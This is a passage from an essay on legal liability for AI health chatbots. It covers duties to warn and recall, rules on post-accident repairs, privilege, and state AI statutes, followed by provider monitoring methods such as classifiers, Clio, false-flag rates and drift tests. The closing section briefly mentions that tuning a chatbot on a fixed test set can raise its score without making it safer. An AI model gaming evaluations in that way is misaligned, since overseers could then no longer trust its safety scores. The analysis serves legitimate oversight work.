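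The provider can also put the warning in the conversation itself, when someone asks about painkillers. A message to every user costs very little to send, whereas tracing the owners of old golf cars is what the Restatement's commentary calls "typically a substantial post-sale undertaking". For the provider, the larger burdens are the work of checking whether an alarm is genuine and the harm to people who are frightened into stopping a medicine they need. Alarms are often false, as the clinicians who reviewed Ash's conversations found, so a provider that passed on every one would often warn people about problems that don't exist.

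Section 10 fits downloadable models poorly. Their developers often do not know who runs them, and a notice on a developer's website may never reach people who use other firms' products built on those models.

### Recalls and rollbacks

A warning leaves the faulty product in use. The duty to recall it, under Section 11 of the Restatement, is much narrower than the duty to warn. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller has voluntarily undertaken one. In both cases, the claimant must also show that the seller handled the recall unreasonably.

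Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, collects decisions in which courts across the country refused to impose any wider duty. The judges mostly reasoned that finding, collecting and replacing goods nationwide would be costly for a manufacturer, and that a government agency has more expertise than a jury to judge whether it is worthwhile.

The argument about cost is weak for a hosted chatbot, since the provider can restore the previous version without collecting anything. But section 11 contains no exception for products that are cheap to recall. A claimant could argue that section 11 does not apply, because the provider supplies its chatbot afresh in every conversation. On that view, answering a patient with a version that had already set off an alarm would be a careless supply and not a failure to recall. This seems to describe hosted services fairly,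 but courts would have to accept it.

In California the claimant may not need that argument, because the Judicial Council's jury instruction No. 1223 covers manufacturers that negligently fail to recall or retrofit a product. Bexis counts California among the states without a duty to recall, relying on *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). That case concerned an over-the-counter medicine that the Food and Drug Administration had decided to leave on sale with a warning while researchers studied it further. No agency has made a comparable decision about most chatbots, so *Ramirez* may be of little help to their providers.

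A provider that does begin a rollback must carry it out carefully. If it restores the old version in its own app but forgets the clinics that connect to the chatbot separately, it could be liable even under section 11.

### Later fixes and later tests in court

Claimants usually want the jury to hear that the company repaired the fault after the accident. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Subsequent Remedial Measures*, largely prevents this. If a measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, no party can use evidence of it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. The judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the other side disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. The rule exists mainly to avoid discouraging repairs. A repair is also poor proof of fault, since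 the company may have made it because of something it learned from the accident.

The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the case, as a committee note of 1997 explains in the U.S. Code (2010). When a product has millions of users, the same repair can therefore be barred as proof of a defect in one user's case but not in another's. If a provider repairs its chatbot in June, a user harmed in May cannot use the repair as proof, but a user can if she was harmed in July because the repair had not yet reached her clinic.

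Federal courts disagree about how closely a later safety measure must relate to the injury for evidence of it to be excluded. McQuillan's *Limiting Limited Liability* (2022) compares two medical cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.*, a woman lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later changed the label to caution against using it for more than twelve hours a day. The Seventh Circuit excluded the new label and called the company's motive for the change irrelevant. In *In re Davol*, on a hernia implant, a trial judge in Ohio required a causal link between the injury and the later measure, because otherwise the rule could cover a change that a company made ten years afterwards for unrelated reasons. McQuillan prefers the second approach. It also seems better for AI, because a provider that updates its chatbot every week could otherwise keep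 much of the chatbot's later history out of evidence by arguing that each update made it slightly safer.

Evidence of tests done after an accident is easier to get before a jury than evidence of fixes made after it. In 1979 a Bell helicopter carrying logs in Montana crashed and killed both pilots. The owner blamed metal fatigue in the trunnion, a part that connected the mast to the rotor blades, while Bell blamed overloading and a reckless pilot. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters, Inc. v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that the results of a stress test done after the crash were admissible, as long as the jury saw nothing about a later remedy. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also limits the rule against evidence of later fixes to "the actual remedial measures themselves". The federal court in Hawaii applied that limit in *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu*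 (2019) and admitted the fire department's report on a firefighter's death, except for its recommendations.

A replay test after an injury is much like the helicopter stress test, because it makes nothing safer by itself. A federal jury in California will therefore probably see the result unless a privilege protects it. Courts elsewhere may exclude it. Massachusetts courts exclude the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident, according to the state's official guide to evidence. Judge Marshall of the federal district court in Arkansas also excluded an investigation by the energy company Chesapeake.

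### The California exception

California's version of the rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, excludes evidence of safety measures taken after an accident only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester*, the state's supreme court considered whether the exclusion also applies to strict liability claims. The manufacturer's vehicle had plunged into a canyon in 1964, and neither the driver nor the injured passenger could remember why. The passenger blamed the aluminium gear box. The manufacturer switched to iron three years after the accident, and the jury heard about the change before awarding him $700,000.

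Justice Mosk (1974), for the majority, held that the jury was entitled to hear evidence of the manufacturer's later change to the product. He reasoned that section 1151 did not apply because strict liability does not depend on negligence or culpable conduct. He also doubted that excluding the evidence would encourage repairs. A landowner might leave a broken step alone for fear that a jury would hold the repair against him, but a company that makes tens of thousands of vehicles has to fix a dangerous part or face many more lawsuits. Justice Clark replied in dissent that manufacturers constantly change their products to cut costs or attract buyers, and that juries would wrongly treat a change as an admission of a defect.

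Both arguments are stronger when the product is a chatbot. A provider with millions of users can hardly leave a known fault in place just to keep evidence of the repair out of one trial. But it changes its system so often, and for so many reasons, that a later version alone proves little. The claimant will need release notes or test results that tie the update to the fault. In 1984, in an opinion by Chief Justice Bird, the same court extended the exception to warnings that a manufacturer issues after an accident.

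*Ault* is also relevant to whether a claimant can use other users' conversations as evidence. Mosk allowed experts to describe two other accidents involving Scouts. Evidence of other accidents can help to prove a defect, its role in the accident, or the company's knowledge of it, if the circumstances were similar and not too remote. The experts had examined the metal and found the same fatigue in all three gear boxes. Someone suing over a chatbot's advice would presumably have to show that other users received the same kind of bad advice from the same version, or from one with the same fault.

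Hawaii's rule also lets claimants use later measures to prove a dangerous defect. *Forma Scientific v. BioSera*, a University of Colorado law review article from around 2000, found that 16 state courts had ruled for admitting such evidence and eight against. Some states may have changed their rules since.

The choice of court can therefore determine what the jury hears. In *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co.*, Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit held that federal courts apply Rule 407 even to claims under the law of a state that would admit evidence of the repair. Davis (2005), in *Applicability of C.R.E. 407 In Federal Court*, expected the same result in Colorado. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California. If someone sues such a company under state law in a California state court, the company usually cannot move the case to federal court solely because the claimant lives in another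 state, so the exception is important for the many chatbot suits filed there.

### Keeping internal reviews secret

The rules on later measures govern what evidence a jury hears. Before trial, the claimant has to obtain the company's documents through discovery, and the company may withhold any that are privileged.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981). An engineer's message asking the company's lawyer about an alarm may be privileged, but the alarm itself is not.

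The work-product rule protects documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can still order disclosure of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get its equivalent without undue hardship. This exception could matter a great deal for replay tests, because if a provider tests the old version and then shuts it down, nobody else can repeat the test.

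Companies can easily overestimate this protection. The bank Capital One had a standing contract with the security firm Mandiant when it suffered a large data breach in 2019. The bank's outside lawyers then signed an agreement with Mandiant for much the same services, now under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report went to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted a very similar report even without a lawsuit. The retailer Target ran two separate inquiries into a breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and in 2015 it was able to keep most of the second secret.

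An AI provider would investigate a serious injury even without a lawsuit, if only to repair the fault, so having a lawyer commission the investigation is unlikely to protect it from discovery. To get that protection, the provider would need a separate investigation that actually serves the lawsuit, and the ordinary one would remain open to discovery.

Some companies have asked courts to recognise a further privilege for "self-critical analysis", meaning candid reviews of their own conduct. Trial courts that accept it usually apply a four-part test. The company must have produced the information by critically examining itself, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, disclosure must be likely to reduce that flow, and the company must have expected the document to stay confidential and kept it so. The privilege is weak, although Foley & Lardner's *Can the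 Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* gives *Tice v. American Airlines* as an example of a successful claim.

The leading case against letting companies withhold internal safety reviews from claimants is *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, injured his back when he slipped on the deck, he said on oil from a faulty mooring device. The cruise company withheld most of the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent. Judge Hall ordered a new trial and disclosure of the minutes. Hall reasoned that companies review safety to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation, and would seldom stop because a claimant might later read the results. The minutes could also show whether the company knew of the danger and how quickly it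 usually dealt with such problems.

Routine monitoring of a chatbot resembles that safety committee's work, so this kind of privilege probably won't protect weekly reports and alarms from before an injury. Hall was more open to protecting investigations after an accident and assessments that the government requires, since it may be unfair to make a company write a damaging document and then give it to its opponent. A provider could use that argument to protect reports required by the new state laws. But *Dowling* applied federal law, and California state courts cannot create a privilege that no statute provides. Whether legislators should create one for safety reviews depends on how companies respond to the risk of disclosure.

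### What following a standard proves

A provider that wants to show reasonable care will often point to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. It covers how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI, and it includes monitoring plans for systems in use, which cover collecting users' reports, responding to incidents and taking a system out of service. The framework sets no limit on how often a system may fail, so a company could follow every step and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a hundred.

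In a negligence case, evidence that a company followed a common standard helps show that it took care, but the jury can still find it careless. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. This reasoning could easily apply to AI companies, which are still working out how to monitor their systems.

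The framework has less weight in strict liability, because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The California Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that industry practice can help a jury weigh a design's risks against its benefits, but that a manufacturer cannot defend a design merely by showing that its competitors did the same.

Failing to follow the framework does not prove negligence, because the framework is voluntary. A claimant's expert can still cite it to show that monitoring after release was a well-known and practicable precaution in 2023. A provider that publicly promised to follow it and did not is in a worse position, because the claimant can use the provider's own description of what care required. The records that the framework encourages may matter more than a provider's claim to have followed it. For example, a dated plan that names who should receive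 an alarm lets a court check whether that person acted.

Legislators can give a standard more weight by making compliance with it part of a legal defence. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or a similar one. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 includes a comparable defence. Neither defence applies to an injured person's ordinary claim for compensation.

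### State statutes and the federal response

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so one patient's internal bleeding would not be reportable. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of these duties. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a claimant would have to seek the documents from the developer. A developer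 that removes passages from what it publishes must keep the full text for five years, which preserves it for possible disclosure.

SB 243, also in force since January 2026, lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish details of it, and refer users in danger to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be of limited use in court because it leaves out the cases the safety system missed. Only a review of real conversations, like the one at Ash, can indicate how many there were.

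Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Providers are likely to rely more on this second argument, and their own logs and alarms may be the best evidence against it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It too leaves enforcement to the state, so it would help an injured person mainly as a source of dated documents.

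Colorado's 2024 Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and deployers to assess the systems' effects every year. The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people about these decisions and keeping records of them.

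Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that state courts are now deciding case by case, and would let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

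President Trump has sought to limit state AI laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, he signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so providers have to comply with state statutes until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If a federal law overrode only statutes about AI, negligence and product liability would survive. A broader law could also block claims under the ordinary duty to warn.

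### The day-170 fix in an American court

Suppose the patient who took ibuprofen on day 150 sues the provider of the health chatbot in a California state court. If the judge accepts that the chatbot is a product, *Ault* lets the jury hear about the fix made on day 170 on the strict liability claim. The patient would use the fix to show that the chatbot could have asked about other medicines. On the negligence claim, section 1151 still excludes the fix as proof of fault. The judge would have to tell the jurors to consider the fix on the strict liability claim but not as proof of negligence, which they may find difficult.

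In a federal court, Rule 407 would exclude the fix as proof of either claim. The patient might still get it admitted if the provider's expert testified that no chatbot could reliably catch dangerous drug combinations, because the provider would then be disputing feasibility. A careful provider will concede feasibility. The provider might have made the fix because of the alarm on day 130, without knowing about the patient. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines whether the rule should protect a company in that position. Under the reasoning in *Chlopek*, the provider's motive would not matter. The judge in *Davol* wanted a link between the injury and the measure, and the patient could argue that there was none here, though the fix did repair the fault that injured him.

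He could still prove his case without evidence of the fix. The day 100 update, the day 120 complaint and the day 130 alarm all came before the injury, so Rule 407 does not exclude them, and under *Dowling* the provider could not withhold the alarm as privileged self-criticism. If the version before day 100 gave the dangerous answer less often, it also proves that a safer chatbot was possible. In a state that accepts section 10, he can also argue that after the alarm the provider should have warned people who had mentioned blood thinners.

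The provider's own replay tests may be harder to obtain. If its engineers ran the plaintiff's conversation a thousand times on day 160 to find the fault, they were doing ordinary repair work, and the Capital One decision suggests that he should get the results. If its lawyers commissioned a separate test for the lawsuit, the work-product rule probably applies. He could still argue that he has a substantial need for those results, since the provider withdrew the old version on day 170 and he cannot run the test himself.

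Any notice to the clinics could also become evidence. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove that defect. If the provider wrote to a Texas clinic on day 170 that the chatbot had been recommending unsafe combinations, the letter could be used against the provider in a Texas court, although the fix it announced could not.

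## What providers learn from systems in use

In the health chatbot example, the alarm on day 130 helps the patient's case under every set of rules described so far. How much it helps depends on how the provider arrived at it, for example through clinicians reading conversations or through software whose warnings are mostly false.

### From a conversation to a decision

Monitoring starts with the provider's logs. Staff can't read millions of conversations a day, so they read a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, and use software to search the rest for individual cases. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (models that sort content into categories such as self-harm), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.

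A classifier usually gives each conversation a score, and the provider flags every conversation above a chosen cut-off. If the provider lowers the cut-off, it catches more of the dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

Complaints are valuable because a user can report what happened after the chat ended, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

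People then review the flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, reviewers look at the context because software can miss a user's intent. They may dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, close the account or, in some cases, refer the user to the police. For child sexual exploitation, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that human experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to see content the classifier misses unless somebody complains.

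OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for the company to alert in a crisis. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small trained team then reviews the case. If the team agrees that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short message without any of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. In a lawsuit, a claimant could compare a delay of, say, two days with that target.

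Some dangers appear only when a reviewer compares several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time. So far they cover only self-harm and harm to others. The patient in the example mentioned his blood thinner weeks before he asked about painkillers, and a similar note might have connected the two chats. A provider that already keeps such notes about suicide risk would have trouble arguing that it could not keep them about medicines.

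A flag marks a single conversation. The provider also tracks rates, such as the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends a drug without asking what else the patient takes, and sets a threshold for each rate in advance. An alarm means that a rate has crossed its threshold, as happened on day 130. Somebody then has to decide whether to investigate, warn users, restore the old version or wait.

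### Grouping conversations to find unknown problems

A classifier finds only the kinds of problem it was built to find. To look for other kinds, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar answers, and uses them to sort the answers into groups. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model gives each remaining group a title and summary, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics,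 Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy.

When Anthropic analyses conversations for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check that it uses in research runs, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. These staff found a network of accounts that was generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. A safety run may therefore show that the company had linked a problem to a claimant's account, whereas a claimant cannot tell from a research run whether his conversation was in a group.

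Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how worrying each conversation was, and they looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A provider that runs this check gets a dated list of what its classifier tends to miss. If one of those gaps later contributes to an injury, the provider will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to doubt the classifier.

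The group titles are easy to misread. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool tends to favor the worst interpretation, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in all of them. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how often a harm occurs. The company has an interest in playing down alarming titles, but its reasons are sound. A claimant who obtains a list of titles should also ask for the conversations behind them. Even an exaggerated title can show that staff had reason to look further.

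In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies with the tool. One study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), covers 249,834 conversations from consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that in over half of them people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Such tasks were most common when people sought professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A provider with this finding could not easily claim that nobody foresaw users relying on its advice. The exact share is less certain because Claude judged each conversation and the researchers could not read them to check.

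### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a week, of which 5,000 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 49,975 | 54,475 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,945,025 | 9,945,525 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct (4,500 out of 54,475). There are 1,999 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, so even the classifier's small error rate produces many false flags.

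Reviewers can sort the flags, but at three minutes per flag the provider would need about 68 full-time reviewers. Adding a second, equally accurate classifier would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's, because about 94% of the conversations that both flagged would then be dangerous. In practice the mistakes overlap, since both would probably flag a novelist's suicide scene.

The 500 missed conversations are much harder to find, because a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one that is dangerous. A provider may therefore know fairly well how many of its flags are false but have only a vague idea of how many dangerous conversations it misses.

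An unread flag is weak evidence by itself that the provider knew a particular user was in danger, but it may prove that the provider should have looked. Negligence also covers what the provider should have known, and courts commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. An 8% chance that someone is about to kill himself easily justifies three minutes of reading. The provider's best defense is that it had 54,000 other flags that week and dealt with the most urgent first. It can support that defense only if it recorded how it ranked them.

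Once a reviewer confirms a flag, the provider knows about that user, and the dispute is then about how quickly it acted. Proving that the provider knew of the general danger is even easier. If its reviewers confirm 8% of a random sample of flags, it knows that thousands of conversations a week are dangerous, even if it cannot identify most of them. That knowledge supports a claim that it should have changed the product or warned all its users.

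### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

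To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians check them, and measured how often the signs appeared in live traffic. It cautions that small differences in method can change the results considerably when events are so rare, and compares the problem of false flags to testing for a rare disease. The post gives no error rates for the detection system. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two thirds of the users in the 0.15% would be false positives. Any distressed users it missed would raise the true figure. The estimates are therefore useful mainly as a rough indication of scale.

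OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in live conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a separate test on more than 1,000 conversations, the new version met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not a failure rate for the 1.2 million users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

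Later posts have not updated the shares. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress. The May post on safety summaries didn't give one either.

The estimates are stronger evidence of notice than of causation. They show that by 27 October 2025 at the latest, OpenAI knew that many people in crisis were probably talking to ChatGPT. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people already in distress also use it. A claimant injured before that date would want the internal drafts, which might show how long before publication the company had the numbers.

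### Detecting drift

An estimate from a single week does not show whether a system is getting worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals mostly check for decline by hand and too rarely, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices. They recommend formal statistical tests with known error rates.

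They distinguish three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital starts treating older patients. In label shift, the condition that the system looks for becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, perhaps because doctors adopt new guidelines. Any of these may leave a system's performance unharmed, so Dolin and colleagues would first test whether the data have changed and then whether the system performs worse. If M₀ is its performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ (tau) the largest acceptable drop, the second test compares two hypotheses:

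H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  (any decline is acceptable)

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ  (the decline is too large)

The provider raises an alarm if the data would be very unlikely under H₀. It has to choose τ itself, which leaves a record of how much decline it would accept. It should also test groups of patients separately, because an average can hide a serious decline in a small group.

The main difficulty is finding out which answers were correct. A confirmed diagnosis may arrive months later or never, and expert reviewers are expensive. Dolin and colleagues therefore want "label-efficient" tests, which need few verified answers. One approach is to have experts check the cases likely to be most informative.

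Reviewing only flagged conversations can save a lot of work. In the earlier example, suppose the number of dangerous conversations doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 a week. Reviewers using random samples would have to read about 47,000 conversations from each week to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they instead read 500 flagged conversations from each week, they could expect to confirm about 41 as dangerous in the first week and 76 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This method works only if the classifier recognises the new danger and has not changed between the two weeks. Counting flags without reading them would be less reliable, because the total would rise by only 8% and a television drama about suicide could easily add as many false flags.

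Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the provider tests fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If it adds each week's data to the old data and retests the total, the chance grows more slowly but still reaches about 19% after ten tests. Testing many groups of patients at once has a similar effect, with a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests.

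The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of planned tests, so that each of 52 weekly tests uses a level of about 0.1%. The provider then needs more data to detect the same change. Dolin and colleagues also point to methods that stay valid however often the provider tests, and others that limit the proportion of alarms that are false.

These choices affect how much weight the alarm on day 130 deserves. The alarm would mean little if the provider ran 20 uncorrected tests a week, because it should then have expected about one false alarm every week. But the provider could hardly dismiss the alarm as a fluke if its procedure had only a 1% chance of a false alarm in the whole year. The provider needs to set the procedure in advance, because otherwise it could choose a method that removes an unwelcome alarm. It also cannot treat the absence of an alarm as proof of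 safety, since a small sample may miss a real decline.

Dolin and colleagues deal only with systems that make predictions, such as diagnostic tools, and leave chatbots to future work. Their tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent. Chatbot conversations can be far from independent, because one automated account may produce thousands of nearly identical ones.

Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release, according to *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, an October 2024 article by Muralidharan and colleagues in *NPJ Digital Medicine*. As its title indicates, the article is about gaps in reporting, so the other 91% could include devices whose manufacturers monitored them without reporting a plan.

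### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025 NIST studied what makes monitoring difficult across the field. Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories. They held three workshops in April and May, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the collection to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into six categories of monitoring, and the researchers sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

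| Category | What it covers | A question for the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How often does it suggest unsafe drug combinations? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Are all the clinics using the same version? |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Do patients understand when to call a doctor? |
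| Security | Attacks and misuse | Can a stranger extract a patient's records? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Does the provider keep logs for as long as it must? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Are fewer patients seeing a doctor in time? |

Participants' most basic complaint was a lack of trusted standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. They also lacked verified answers to measure performance against, and human reviewers could not keep up as systems gained users. Others mentioned the cost, the shortage of qualified staff, and competitive pressure to release products quickly.

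Fragmented logs may be the most serious of these barriers for an injured person. In the clinic example, the model's developer may have one log, the chatbot's provider another, and the clinic a third that covers the connection to patient records. Unless the three logs use a common identifier and accurate clocks, an expert may be unable to reconstruct what information the chatbot had when it recommended ibuprofen.

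The NIST study collects experts' opinions and does not measure how common each problem is. The number of comments on a topic depends partly on who came to the workshops. Still, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests researchers have neglected how people use these systems. A provider could cite the study to argue that nobody had agreed on how to monitor a chatbot. A claimant could answer that the study publicly listed drift and missing logs as known problems in March 2026.

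### What live data leave out

The provider sees the conversation but rarely what happens afterwards. If the patient with internal bleeding never returns to the chatbot, his log looks much like a satisfied user's. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot show how conversations affect the outside world, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

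Live data also lack a comparison group. If complaints about bleeding double after an update, the update may be the cause, or the clinics may have begun offering the chatbot to older patients in the same month. The research organisation METR faced a similar problem in its part of Anthropic's pilot. It used a sample from the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, but users may also have changed how they worked during those weeks. A provider can reduce this problem by giving an update to a random half of its users first. If the two halves are large and differ only in the version they use, a clear difference in outcomes is good evidence that the update caused it. Replay tests can provide another kind of comparison.

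Providers often cannot see how their models are used inside other firms' products. Anthropic's pilot excluded its business plans and all customers who connect their own software to Claude. The company's safety runs cover some of that connected traffic but leave out certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. A finding about Claude's consumer users may therefore not hold for patients who use the same model under a clinic's name. Deployers also miss some use. Rao and colleagues note that employees sometimes use personal AI accounts for work, so a hospital may have no record that a nurse asked a chatbot about a dose.

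### Keeping logs or deleting them

A court would ideally have a complete log of the conversation, kept until the time limit for claims has passed. But the user's privacy would be better protected if the provider deleted the conversation soon after it ended, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and anything a company stores may leak or become evidence in someone else's lawsuit.

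The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The chance that some user may sue would hardly justify storing everyone's conversations for years. But Article 18 lets people ask a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete if they need the data for a legal claim. In the German version of the example, the patient could use this right to save his conversation if he acted before the provider deleted it on day 330. Many injured people will not know by then that they have a claim. Once a lawsuit begins, a court may order the company to preserve its logs, possibly including those of users unconnected to the case.

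Keeping only flagged conversations is a poor compromise, because the provider deletes the dangerous ones that its classifier missed. In the example of 10 million conversations, it would delete 500 of these each week and store about 50,000 harmless ones, many on sensitive subjects. The users in those 500 conversations may have the strongest claims, because the safety system gave them no protection.

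Keeping only grouped summaries protects privacy better, though imperfectly. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used invented medical chats to show that Clio's summaries can leak private details. An outside audit commissioned by Anthropic found no violation, but they dispute that it ruled out such leaks. Summaries are also of little use to an individual claimant, who needs the exact words exchanged with the chatbot.

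A better compromise might be to delete the text after a fixed period but keep the time, the version number, the settings and a fingerprint of the conversation, which is a short code computed from the text that almost any change would alter. If the patient had saved his own copy, an expert could check that nobody had altered it by comparing its fingerprint with the stored one. The provider would hold far less sensitive material, but a patient who had kept no copy would still have lost his best evidence.

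## Testing a released system again under controlled conditions

If a record of the patient's conversation still exists, an expert can rerun it on different versions of the chatbot. Inputs vary in live data, but this test keeps them the same, so it can isolate the effect of an update.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, the provider reruns a fixed set of, say, 1,000 medical questions after every update. If engineers tune the chatbot on those questions, its score can improve without the chatbot becoming safer.

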